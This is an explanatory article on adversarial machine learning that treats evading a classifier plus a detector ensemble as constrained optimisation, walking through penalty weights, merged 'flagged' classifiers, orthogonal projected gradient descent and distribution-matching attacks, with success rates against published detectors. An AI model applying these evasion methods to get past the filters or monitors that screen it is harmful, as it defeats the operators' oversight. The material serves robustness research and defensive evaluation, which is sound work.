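# Evasion as constrained optimisation: why detectors with high-dimensional inputs can be fooled together

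## Detectors, evasion and adversarial examples

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made while a machine-learning system is in use, that avoids detection and still yields the output the attacker wants. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until the mail filter lets it through, or a criminal might pad a malicious PDF file with harmless material until a scanner rates it clean. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, grew out of computer security in the 2000s and became a large subject after 2013, when researchers found the same weakness in image-recognition networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reports more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

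The target system is the classifier or generative model from which the attacker wants something. A detector, or filter, screens the inputs to the target system. A spam filter is both, because it screens messages and is also the classifier the spammer has to get past. An operator who does not trust one detector can run several, called a detector ensemble, and reject an input if any one of them flags it.

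### Inputs as points, detectors as scores

To a program, an input is a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in total. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The number of entries is the input dimension, d. Files can also be represented as vectors. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues described each PDF by how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in its structure, which makes d about 100.

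A classifier assigns a label to every point in this space, including the vast majority that no real image or file will ever occupy. This divides the space into regions, one or more for each label, with boundaries between them. Changing an input moves its point, and the label changes when the point crosses a boundary into a region with a different label.

A detector assigns each input one of two labels. It computes a score for the input and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate inputs. The share of legitimate inputs flagged is the false-alarm rate, and in practice it limits how low the threshold can be set. A mail provider that handles ten million legitimate messages a day and tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.5% will hold back 50,000 of them daily. Because a detector that flags everything misses no attacks, a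 miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Biggio and colleagues therefore fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.5% before counting how many malicious PDFs got through.

Both rates are averages over a set of test inputs, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding any failures, but an attacker with an efficient way to search for them could find one despite their rarity.

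### Gradients and norms

The gradient is usually the efficient way to search for an input that evades the detector. For a score that depends on d numbers, the gradient is a list of d rates, each measuring how fast the score changes when one coordinate moves and the others stay fixed. As a vector, it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the score falls fastest in the opposite direction.

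Take a toy detector with three inputs and the score

$$g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3.$$

This detector is linear, meaning its score is a weighted sum, so its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) everywhere. In a neural network the gradient differs from point to point, so an attacker computes it, takes a small step, and computes it again. Biggio and colleagues found that this search stalled on some of their neural-network detectors, which had wide flat regions where the gradient was close to zero. They added a term that pulled the malicious file towards known legitimate ones so that the search could continue.

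An attacker also needs a measure of how much an input has changed. The difference between the changed input and the original is the perturbation, and a norm turns it into a single number for its size. Suppose three pixel values go from (120, 80, 200) to (123, 80, 196), so that the perturbation is (3, 0, −4). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three measures in wide use, and they give three different answers:

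- The largest change to any coordinate, written L∞, is 4.
- The Euclidean length, written L2, is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
- The number of changed coordinates, written L0, is 2. (Strictly this is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double it, but the literature treats it as one.)

An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. The right limit depends on the task. For malware, the size of the change may hardly matter as long as the program still does its damage.

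The toy detector also shows how much the direction of a perturbation matters. The perturbation (3, 0, −4) raises the score by 4. The perturbation (−4, 4, −4) has the same largest coordinate change, but every coordinate has the sign opposite to the gradient's, and it lowers the score by 14.

### What attackers aim at and what they know

Evasion changes only the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself to plant a fault they can use in the finished system.

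An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong output and untargeted if any wrong output will do. It is easier to make a classifier mislabel a picture of a cat than to make it label the picture an ambulance. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls these attacks "error-specific" and "error-generic" and keeps "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, so the word can mean different things in different papers. The distinction disappears for a detector with two labels, and attackers usually care about only one direction of error, since they gain little by making a harmless program look like malware.

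Whether the attacker responds to the defence matters more. A static attacker uses a method worked out beforehand, perhaps against some other system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of it.

A detector can seem robust because the attack used to test it was weak. Biggio and Roli recount an example from 2013, when Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDFs and then attacked it themselves. Against a version with a curved, nonlinear boundary, their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but supposed that an attacker would find the nonlinearity hard to invert. However, their strategy was suited to linear detectors. Biggio and colleagues evaded detection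 by following the gradient of the nonlinear score instead, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

Even a sound attack method can fail because of how it is implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared two software libraries' versions of one standard image attack. They scored each by how close it came to the best result that any attack in their benchmark achieved. One version reached 90.9% and the other 26%, so a defender who used the second library would have been falsely reassured. For such reasons, Carlini and colleagues regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same rule to models that predict how an environment will respond to actions. It classes any study that tries a fixed perturbation on a fixed defence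 as non-adaptive, and does not accept it as evidence of robustness to an informed attacker.

Attackers also differ in what they can see, and the literature sorts them roughly into three levels.

- With full knowledge ("white-box"), the attacker has the detector's design and trained parameters and can compute its gradient directly.
- With a surrogate ("grey-box"), the attacker lacks the parameters, trains a stand-in on similar data, attacks the stand-in, and relies on the result carrying over to the real detector.
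- With query access only ("black-box"), the attacker submits inputs and observes the score, or merely the verdict, that comes back.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) applies this scheme to language models and adds a "no-box" level for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access. The boundaries between levels are loose. Biggio and Roli point out that even a supposedly ignorant attacker knows what task the system performs, and therefore roughly what data its makers trained it on.

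Tests of a detector normally assume that the attacker has full knowledge of it. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle by allowing a defender to keep a secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system, but not to rely on hiding the method. The assumption also has empirical support. Biggio and colleagues gave their surrogate-based attacker only 100 sample files, a fifth as many as the real detector's training set, along with the detector's verdicts on them. Without the term that imitates legitimate files, that attacker evaded detection only slightly less often than one with full knowledge.

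### From spam filters to image networks

Research on evasion began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that nearly all data-mining methods assumed that the data would not change in response to the analysis, whereas spammers and fraudsters change their data to cause false negatives. They modelled the filter and the spammer as players in a game, and assumed that the spammer had perfect knowledge of the filter. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn from outside. They gave efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers well enough to attack them, and showed that the algorithms worked on real spam data.

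Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) examines a trick that spammers were already using, in which they append words typical of legitimate mail to lower a message's total score. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek's tests showed that adding random or merely common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter, a simple statistical filter that weighs the evidence of each word separately. Meanwhile, spammers moved their text into attached images. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to the images.

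The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues gave a general procedure for evading any detector whose score has a gradient. In their PDF tests, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. Even so, five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, developed a similar method for a different purpose. By Biggio and Roli's account, they were trying to find out what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. They expected to see the change in the object or its background, but it was almost invisible. They called the altered images adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err.

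In their measurements on handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) made one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, which rules out simple fragility as the explanation. Many of the altered images also misled other networks. Theorists are still studying why such small changes suffice, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

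Security engineers typically respond to a component that sometimes fails by adding another. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that already combines several models, each examining a different aspect of the page image. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without computing any gradients.

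If three detectors each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a thousand. This calculation holds for attacks that arrive at random, but it does not apply to an attacker who searches for a single input that all three score below their thresholds. Whether such an input exists close to the original depends on how much room there is to search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early reason to think that this room grows with the input dimension. In a weighted sum, changes too small to notice in any one coordinate can all push the score the same way, so their total effect can grow in proportion to the number of coordinates while the largest single change stays the same. A small colour image has 3,072 coordinates, compared with three in the toy detector.

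## Evasion written as an optimisation problem

An attacker who faces several detectors needs one input that passes all of them and still gets the wanted output from the target system. The input also has to look or work like a legitimate one, and the attacker usually wants it to stay close to the original. For an original input x and a perturbation δ, these requirements make up a single problem:

$$
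\begin{aligned}
\min_{\delta}\quad & \|\delta\| \\
\text{subject to}\quad & g_j(x+\delta) \le \tau_j \quad \text{for } j = 1,\dots,k \\
& f(x+\delta) \in T \\
& x+\delta \in P
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line gives the objective, which is to minimise ‖δ‖, the size of the perturbation in a chosen norm. The other lines are constraints, and a solution must satisfy all of them. The inputs that meet every constraint form the feasible set.

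There are k detectors, and detector j passes an input if its score g_j is at most its threshold τ_j. The inputs that pass all k form the accepted set. Adding a detector can shrink the accepted set but never enlarge it. Papers often subtract the threshold from the score, so that a positive result means the input is flagged.

The function f is the target system, and T is the target output. For a classifier, T is a set of labels, containing one label in a targeted attack and every label except the correct one in an untargeted attack. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each label, called a logit, and choose the label with the highest score. The attacker therefore has to raise the logit of some label in T above the logits of all labels outside T. A spam filter is both the detector and the target system, so the constraints on g and f are the same and one can be removed.

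A generative model writes text or draws an image instead of choosing from a list of labels, so many different outputs may serve the attacker equally well. T might be all replies that assert a particular false claim, and the attacker then needs a rule for deciding whether a reply belongs to T. Many generative models also choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. The constraint then requires the output to fall in T with at least a stated probability. The problem otherwise keeps the same form. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) already cited adversarial examples against generative models.

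P is the set of plausible inputs. Plausibility is hard to measure, but some parts of it are easy to write down. Biggio and Roli give each coordinate a lower and an upper limit, which can keep pixel values between 0 and 255. Setting both limits to a pixel's original value keeps that pixel unchanged, which is useful when the attacker can alter a physical object but not the background behind it.

### The smallest change or a fixed budget

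The problem above asks for the smallest change that succeeds. The other standard form fixes a perturbation budget ε and asks for the best result within it:

$$
\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,
$$

with the detector and plausibility constraints as before. L is a loss, a number that falls as the target system gets closer to producing the target output. The two forms are linked. If the smallest successful change to an image has size 3, every attack with a budget of 2 must fail, while an attack with a budget of 4 has something to find.

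Biggio and colleagues used a fixed budget against their PDF detectors. They reasoned that a defender can catch a file that scores just below the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly. An attacker therefore does better to push the score as low as the budget allows.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. In their view, minimal changes are good for measuring a network's sensitivity, but a security test should assume that the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget, and it should be repeated at many budgets and the results plotted. They report such curves for the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 objects. One version of the system rejected any image whose internal representation in the network lay too far from those of the training images. This rule helped only against small perturbations, so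 a test at one small budget would have greatly overstated its effectiveness. At larger budgets, the representations of altered images became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the images still looked nothing like it.

The choice of form also affects whether results are comparable. Cinà and colleagues point out that some papers report the share of attacks that succeed at a fixed budget, while others report the median size of a successful perturbation.

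A less common form penalises changes instead of limiting them. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016), the attacker minimises the detector's score plus a penalty for modifying the input. If the best modified input still gets flagged, the attacker keeps the original. This allows for a spammer who could get past the filter only by spoiling the advertisement.

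### Why adding a detector makes the problem harder

The fixed-budget form became popular partly because it is easier to solve. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why that advantage disappears once there is a detector.

The explanation depends on convexity. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Perturbations within an L2 or L∞ budget form a convex set (a ball or a box). The inputs that a neural network assigns a particular label generally do not, because the network's boundaries bend and its regions can have holes or separate pieces.

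When there is only a classifier to fool, the smallest-change form constrains the attacker to inputs that the network gives label t. These form a non-convex set, which is hard to search. Exchanging the objective and the constraint avoids this difficulty, because the attacker then minimises the loss and the only constraint is the budget, which is convex. Projected gradient descent works well on this problem. The attacker takes a step that lowers the loss and, if the step leads outside the budget, moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. For an L∞ budget, moving back only requires clipping. If a pixel started at 120 and the budget is 8, a value of 131 is clipped to 128.

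With a detector, the attacker must meet two non-convex requirements, one on the label and one on the detector's score. Either can become the objective, but the other remains as a non-convex constraint. *PAD* (2023), a study of malware detection, describes the same obstacle, noting that the constraint that keeps the detector's score below its threshold may not be linear, in which case the usual projection no longer works.

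This difficulty arises particularly with curved detectors. A linear detector, such as the toy one with three inputs, accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. That region is convex, and so is the set of inputs that several linear detectors all accept. For the form of the problem that penalises changes to the input, Li and colleagues show that if the score is convex and the inputs are continuous, the attacker's problem has a unique solution that can be found in polynomial time. They add that evasion is NP-hard under many attack models in the earlier literature, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

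### Penalties and their weights

The usual way to deal with an awkward constraint is to drop it and add a penalty for violating it. With one detector, the fixed-budget problem becomes

$$
\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta) + \lambda\, g(x+\delta).
$$

This is the penalty form, also called a Lagrangian relaxation. The weight λ sets the importance of lowering the detector score relative to lowering the classifier loss. The attacker can use ordinary gradient descent again, but has to choose λ.

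Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the same difficulty for the smallest-change form, which minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the loss. If c is too small, the search hardly moves the input and the label stays the same, while a c that is too large changes the label but leaves the input far from the original. They find c by binary search. The best value is roughly one divided by the size of the loss's gradient, so if the loss varies over several orders of magnitude, no constant works well. They therefore build the loss from logits, which vary much less than the probabilities computed from them.

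*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) cites evidence that the best weight λ varies by orders of magnitude across images and models. Bryniarski and colleagues add that, because a neural network's loss is not convex, λ has to suit both the beginning and the end of the search, and in the worst case no single value does.

One remedy is to let the algorithm adjust the weights during the search. The augmented Lagrangian method estimates a separate weight, or multiplier, for each constraint and adds a squared penalty for violations. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses this method to look for one perturbation that works on a set of inputs and satisfies the application's constraints. The squared penalties move the search towards the feasible set while the multipliers are still inaccurate, and the multipliers remove the need for the squared penalties to grow without limit.

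Researchers still commonly test detectors with a joint objective. *GraphRectify* (2026), for example, runs four attacks, each designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. The weight λ in the joint objective does not always matter much. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 against its own detector, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Robust accuracy, roughly the share of attacked images on which the attack fails, was between 20.72% and 23.39%, so the detector did badly at all three settings.

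### Treating "flagged" as another label

Carlini and Wagner found a way to turn a classifier and a detector back into a single classifier. Suppose the classifier has N labels with logits Z₁(x) to Z_N(x), and the detector's score D(x) is positive when it flags the input. They define a merged classifier G with one extra label, "flagged":

$$
G(x)_i =
\begin{cases}
Z_i(x) & \text{if } i \le N \\
(D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_j(x) & \text{if } i = N+1
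\end{cases}
$$

Say the classifier's top logit is 5. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra logit is (−0.5 + 1) × 5 = 2.5. This is less than 5, so the ordinary label wins and the input passes. If the detector's score is 0.2, the extra logit is 1.2 × 5 = 6, which beats 5, and the merged classifier's answer is "flagged". (The arithmetic relies on the top logit being positive. With a negative one the comparison would be reversed.)

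An attacker who makes G give the target label has therefore both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so any attack designed for one classifier works. He et al. extended the construction to several detectors by setting D(x) to the highest of their scores. This matches an ensemble that rejects an input if any member does. With scores of −1.2, −0.5 and 0.2, D(x) is 0.2 and the input is flagged. With scores of −1.2, −0.5 and −0.1, D(x) is −0.1 and the input passes.

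Carlini and Wagner chose this way of combining the two scores over simpler ones because it is mostly linear, so its values stay on the scale of the logits and a usable constant c exists. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used it to attack a detector that Gong and colleagues had trained to separate clean images from adversarial ones. The attack succeeded every time, with a mean L2 perturbation of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they attacked a detector by Metzen and colleagues that reads the classifier's inner layers. The perturbation grew by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images remained indistinguishable from the originals.

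### Wasted perturbation

Minimising a weighted sum can favour an input that fails as an attack. Suppose λ is 1, and both the classifier loss and the detector score must fall below zero for the attack to succeed. One candidate input has a loss of 1 and a detector score of −3, for a total of −2. Another has −0.1 for both, for a total of −0.2. Only the second is a successful attack, but the search ranks the first higher because its total is lower.

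The first candidate shows what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste, where an input satisfies one constraint by a wide margin while still violating another. The perturbation budget used to push the detector's score far below its threshold could have been used to change the label.

Carlini and Wagner had already used a partial remedy. Against one detector, they added a penalty that drops to zero once the input looks more typical than half of the training images, so that the search gains nothing by going further. Bryniarski and colleagues remove the weighted sum entirely. Each step of their selective attack works on only one requirement. If the classifier does not yet give the target label, the step lowers the classifier's loss; otherwise, it lowers the detector's score.

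The selective attack can go round in circles. When the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step on the classifier undoes the previous step on the detector. The orthogonal attack avoids this by removing from each step the part that would affect the other requirement. To lower the classifier's loss without disturbing the detector, the attacker replaces the loss gradient ∇L with

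$$
\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g,
$$

which is at right angles to the detector's gradient ∇g. (Under the usual convention, the formula printed in the paper has the projection the wrong way round, but the text states the intended property.)

For example, let ∇L be (1, 0) and ∇g be (−0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. A plain step against ∇L lowers the loss at a rate of 1 but raises the detector's score at a rate of 0.8. The formula gives (0.36, 0.48). A step against this vector lowers the loss at a rate of only 0.36, but the detector's score does not change. This is accurate only for very small steps, because the gradients change as the input moves.

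Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four published image defences that nobody had broken. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training so that an attacker's search will find them, then checks for their signature. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal activity. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a partner network given a transformed image. The fourth defence uses statistics on neighbouring pixels taken from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images.

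The table gives the share of targeted attacks that both produced the target label and escaped detection, using the better of the two attacks in each case. Budgets are L∞ limits on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Success reported by the defence's makers | Budget 0.01, 5% false alarms | Budget 0.031, 5% false alarms | Budget 0.031, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
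| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger budget, the attacks cut the accuracy of all four protected classifiers to 0%, and the detectors did no better than chance at telling attacks from legitimate images. Even if set to flag half of all legitimate images, the detectors would have missed most of the attacks.

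These attackers had full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. The evidence is strongest for the honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis, whose makers examined the altered images and confirmed the result. It is weaker for steganalysis, where Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's original combination of classifiers with a small neural network and tested only the simpler of its two sets of statistics. They also warn against applying their method blindly to future defences. On Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded only 37.4% of the time, compared with 83% for the selective attack.

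### Existence, size and findability

The claim that an attacker can evade a set of detectors may mean any of three things:

- A solution exists: at least one input satisfies all the constraints.
- A solution is small: one of those inputs lies within a stated distance of the original.
- A solution can be found: some procedure reaches it with the time and information that a real attacker has.

Sometimes a solution obviously exists. If the attacker wants the label "ambulance" and does not care about staying close to a picture of a cat, an ordinary photograph of an ambulance will do, since any usable detector will pass it. In other cases there may be no solution, for example when the target output requires some coordinate to exceed 2 and a detector flags every input for which that coordinate exceeds 1. A defender could guarantee that no solution exists by flagging every input whose output falls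 in T, but for an image classifier that would also reject all the genuine ambulances.

A perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector may exist but be large. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector by Feinman and colleagues that flags an image if the network's representation of it is unlike those of training images with the same label. They could evade it on handwritten digits, but the mean perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the change. On colour photographs the detector was no use even against an attacker who ignored it, because it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

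A failure to find a solution is easy to misread, because a solution may still exist. Feinman and colleagues' second detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with their merged classifier, it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the detector's score, which depends on probabilities instead of logits, so that no constant c suited the search. They then used a loss that is low when many random versions of the network agree on the target label, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations were not especially small, with a mean of 3.68 on digits, which is close to what people can see.

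In the honeypot result, success rose from 2% to 100% without any increase in the permitted perturbation, so here too small solutions had existed for essentially every image and the earlier attacks had missed them. On Dense Layer Analysis, the selective attack shows that at least 83% of the attacks had a solution within the smaller budget, and the orthogonal attack missed more than half of those.

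A successful attack therefore settles all three questions for the input concerned. A failed one leaves them all open, so the experiment does not show whether the remaining 17% of attacks on Dense Layer Analysis had no solution at that budget or had one that both methods missed. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) describes a similar case, a detector that combines two tests whose gradients often conflict when the perturbation is small. The attacker can make progress on both tests together only when the perturbation is large. Conflicting gradients make the search harder, which the paper treats as a strength of the detector, but they do not prove that the feasible set is empty. At a budget of 8/255, the orthogonal attack reduced detection performance to 13.8% in the worst case, although the paper reports 94.5% with an additional component.

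The distinction also matters to defenders who train on attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains a detector against an attacker who searches for the worst input at each stage. Finding that input exactly is intractable, so the paper approximates the search with projected gradient descent. Li and colleagues analyse a related method, which repeatedly retrains a classifier on inputs that evade it. They prove a limit on the damage an attacker can do, but the basic proof assumes that the defender's search finds the same evasions as the attacker's. If a real attacker searches better, the guarantee no longer applies.

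## What makes a perturbation minimal and plausible

A perturbation is minimal if no smaller one would evade the detector, where size is the distance between the changed input and the original. It is plausible if the changed input could pass for a legitimate one, which may not depend on the original.

A perturbation can be minimal or plausible without being both. If an attacker's search raises a pixel's brightness from the maximum of 255 to 256, or from 120 to 120.4, the change is tiny, but an ordinary image file cannot store the new value, so the altered image cannot exist. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore limits pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255. A spammer who rewrites an advertisement from scratch as a friendly note produces a message that reads like ordinary mail but keeps hardly a word of the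 original.

### What a norm captures and misses

If no pixel changes by more than a level or two out of 255, people cannot see the difference, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat. A researcher can therefore give a known image's label to all its near neighbours without asking anyone to look at them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. It reduces the work of testing, because any change in the classifier's answer within the neighbourhood must be an error.

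A change with a large norm can still be hard to see. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels whose left half is black (0) and right half is white (255), moving the edge one pixel to the right turns one pixel in each of the 28 rows from white to black. The L∞ size of this change is 255, the largest possible, and its L2 size is 255 × √28, or about 1,349, yet few people would notice it. Making every black pixel 48 levels lighter and every white pixel 48 levels darker has almost the same L2 size, but it visibly greys the whole picture.

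Gilmer and colleagues also point out that whether an observer notices a change depends on how long they have to decide and whether they have any reason to look for differences. No norm on the pixels accounts for these factors.

### Whether attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it only within a norm bound. They then sorted attacks by what kind of input the attacker has to produce, and looked for a real attacker who works under such rules.

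| What the attacker has to deliver | Example |
|---|---|
| An input that nobody can tell from a given original | No compelling case found |
| A given original with its content intact | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that has to get past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
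| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

People who watch a pirated boxing match put up with cropping or a re-filmed television screen, so the pirate doesn't need to make changes to the video invisible. Papers on defences often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead. Some attackers need no perturbation at all, because they can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs helps these attackers.

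Gilmer and colleagues attacked a well-known defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, so the digit stayed legible, and the defence failed completely. A cruder attack drew a random line across the image. With no access to the model beyond its queries, it needed a median of six to find an error. The background changes were so large that a norm limit loose enough to allow them would also have allowed images of other digits. Raising the limit therefore cannot ensure that the original digit stays legible.

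Part of the reply comes from Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the same paper, who notes that work on small perturbations is useful basic research when it exposes shortcomings in networks, and that it may bear on security later. He also thinks the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than whether an attacker can easily find the errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the small-norm test as an easily scored toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that so far the solutions don't seem to have carried over.

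Testing a detector with small changes can be useful even if real attackers aren't limited to them. An image classifier that errs on an invisible change has still made an error, and an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. Failing such a test therefore counts against a system, but passing gives a defender little basis for claiming that the system will withstand someone who crops the image, redraws it or starts from scratch. If the attacker has no reason to stay close to the original, the plausibility constraint is the main limit on the attack.

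### Writing plausibility into the problem

The simplest way to constrain a perturbation is to set a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate, as Biggio and Roli do. In the PDF tests, where the attacker could only add keywords, Biggio and colleagues set each keyword's lower limit at its original count and its upper limit at 100, close to the 95th percentile in their data.

Bounds apply to each coordinate separately, so a file can keep every count within range and still have a combination of counts that no legitimate file has. This is likely with a linear detector because its gradient never changes, so the attack raises the count of the most useful keyword to its limit and then moves on to the next.

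**Closeness to legitimate data.** The term that Biggio and colleagues added to keep their search moving measures how densely known legitimate files surround the altered one. With it, the attacker solves

$$
\min_{x}\; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)
$$

within the usual budget. The points x₁ to xₙ are legitimate files, and the kernel k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. In the PDF tests, k was e raised to the power of minus the distance over 10, where the distance is the total difference in keyword counts. A legitimate file at distance 10 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 50 contributes 0.007, so only fairly close files have much pull.

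The term also helps an attacker who works from a surrogate, because it draws the search towards legitimate files, where the surrogate is more reliable. In regions with no training data, nothing constrained the detector's score, so the surrogate and the real detector may disagree. The term raised the rate of evasion against nonlinear detectors. It lowered the rate against linear ones, because the search took a less direct path and used up its permitted changes on the way.

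Density is an imperfect proxy for plausibility. When Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7, the result hardly resembled a 7 without the density term. Adding the term made the result look like a blend of the two digits, which is closer to the legitimate data but still not something people write.

**Matching the distribution inside the network.** A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Many detectors assume that adversarial images have unusual representations. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, attack that assumption with what they call the statistical indistinguishability attack. It alters a batch of images together and solves

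$$
\min_{\Delta}\; \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\, X_0+\Delta) + \sum_{j} L(x_j+\Delta_j,\, T_j).
$$

X₀ is the batch of originals, Δ the set of perturbations and T_j the label wanted for image j. X_g is a set of natural images that the network already assigns those labels. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar points are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. It is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution. The sum runs over all N layers, and the L∞ norm of each perturbation must stay within a limit, normally 0.03.

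The attack has to cover all the layers. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the fifth layer of one network, a detector at that layer caught 3% of batches, but a detector at the fourteenth layer caught all of them. An older method gives each altered image the representation of one natural image. Its images could pass one at a time, but as a group they were still distributed differently from natural images, and detectors at most layers caught over 60% of batches.

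These detectors examined whole batches and had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance. They needed at most 50 images to catch standard attacks every time. The new attack, which used full knowledge of the network, gave 94% to 100% of the images their target labels, and the best detector at any layer caught 4% to 9% of batches of 300. That held for three network designs and two image collections. A more specialised detector did better in one of the six cases, with a detection rate of 28%. Its rate reached 78% on another network when it was given 2,000 altered images, half of them for tuning.

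The weight γ again controls the trade-off between the two requirements. In one test, γ = 32 gave a 97% success rate and a 6% detection rate. Raising γ to 128 cut the detection rate to 0.3%, but also cut the success rate to 58%.

Kaya and colleagues also tried the attack on four published detectors that examine images one at a time. To catch 95% of the altered images, these detectors would have had to flag between 88% and 95% of natural images, compared with 95% for random guessing. Three of the four had done far better against a standard attack, but the fourth had done poorly against that too.

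However, the disguise works less well on a network it wasn't made for. When the attackers prepared their images on a surrogate, only 24% to 46% fooled the real classifier, and the best detector at any layer caught 84% to 99% of batches of 100. An image that passes a detector also may not look normal to a person. In another experiment, Kaya and colleagues altered photographs of Boeing 747s until a detector could no longer distinguish them from 737s. The detection rate fell from 100% to zero, but a person who knows aircraft would presumably still have seen a 747.

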